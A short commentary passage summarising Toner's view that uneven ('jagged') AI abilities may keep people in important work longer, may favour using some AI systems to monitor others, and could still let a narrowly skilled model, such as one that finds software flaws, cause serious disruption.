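Toner thinks lasting gaps in AI abilities could keep people involved in important work for longer, and are probably good news for methods that use some AI systems to monitor and constrain others. She also thinks that people who hope to use AI for safety research or for defence against cyberattacks and disease should push those uses forward now, because they can't assume that all abilities will arrive together.

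Toner stresses that even if jaggedness lasts, AI could still cause severe disruption in the short run and eventually surpass people at most or all things. For example, a model that is very good at finding software flaws can do a great deal of damage even if it never learns to organise a summer camp.
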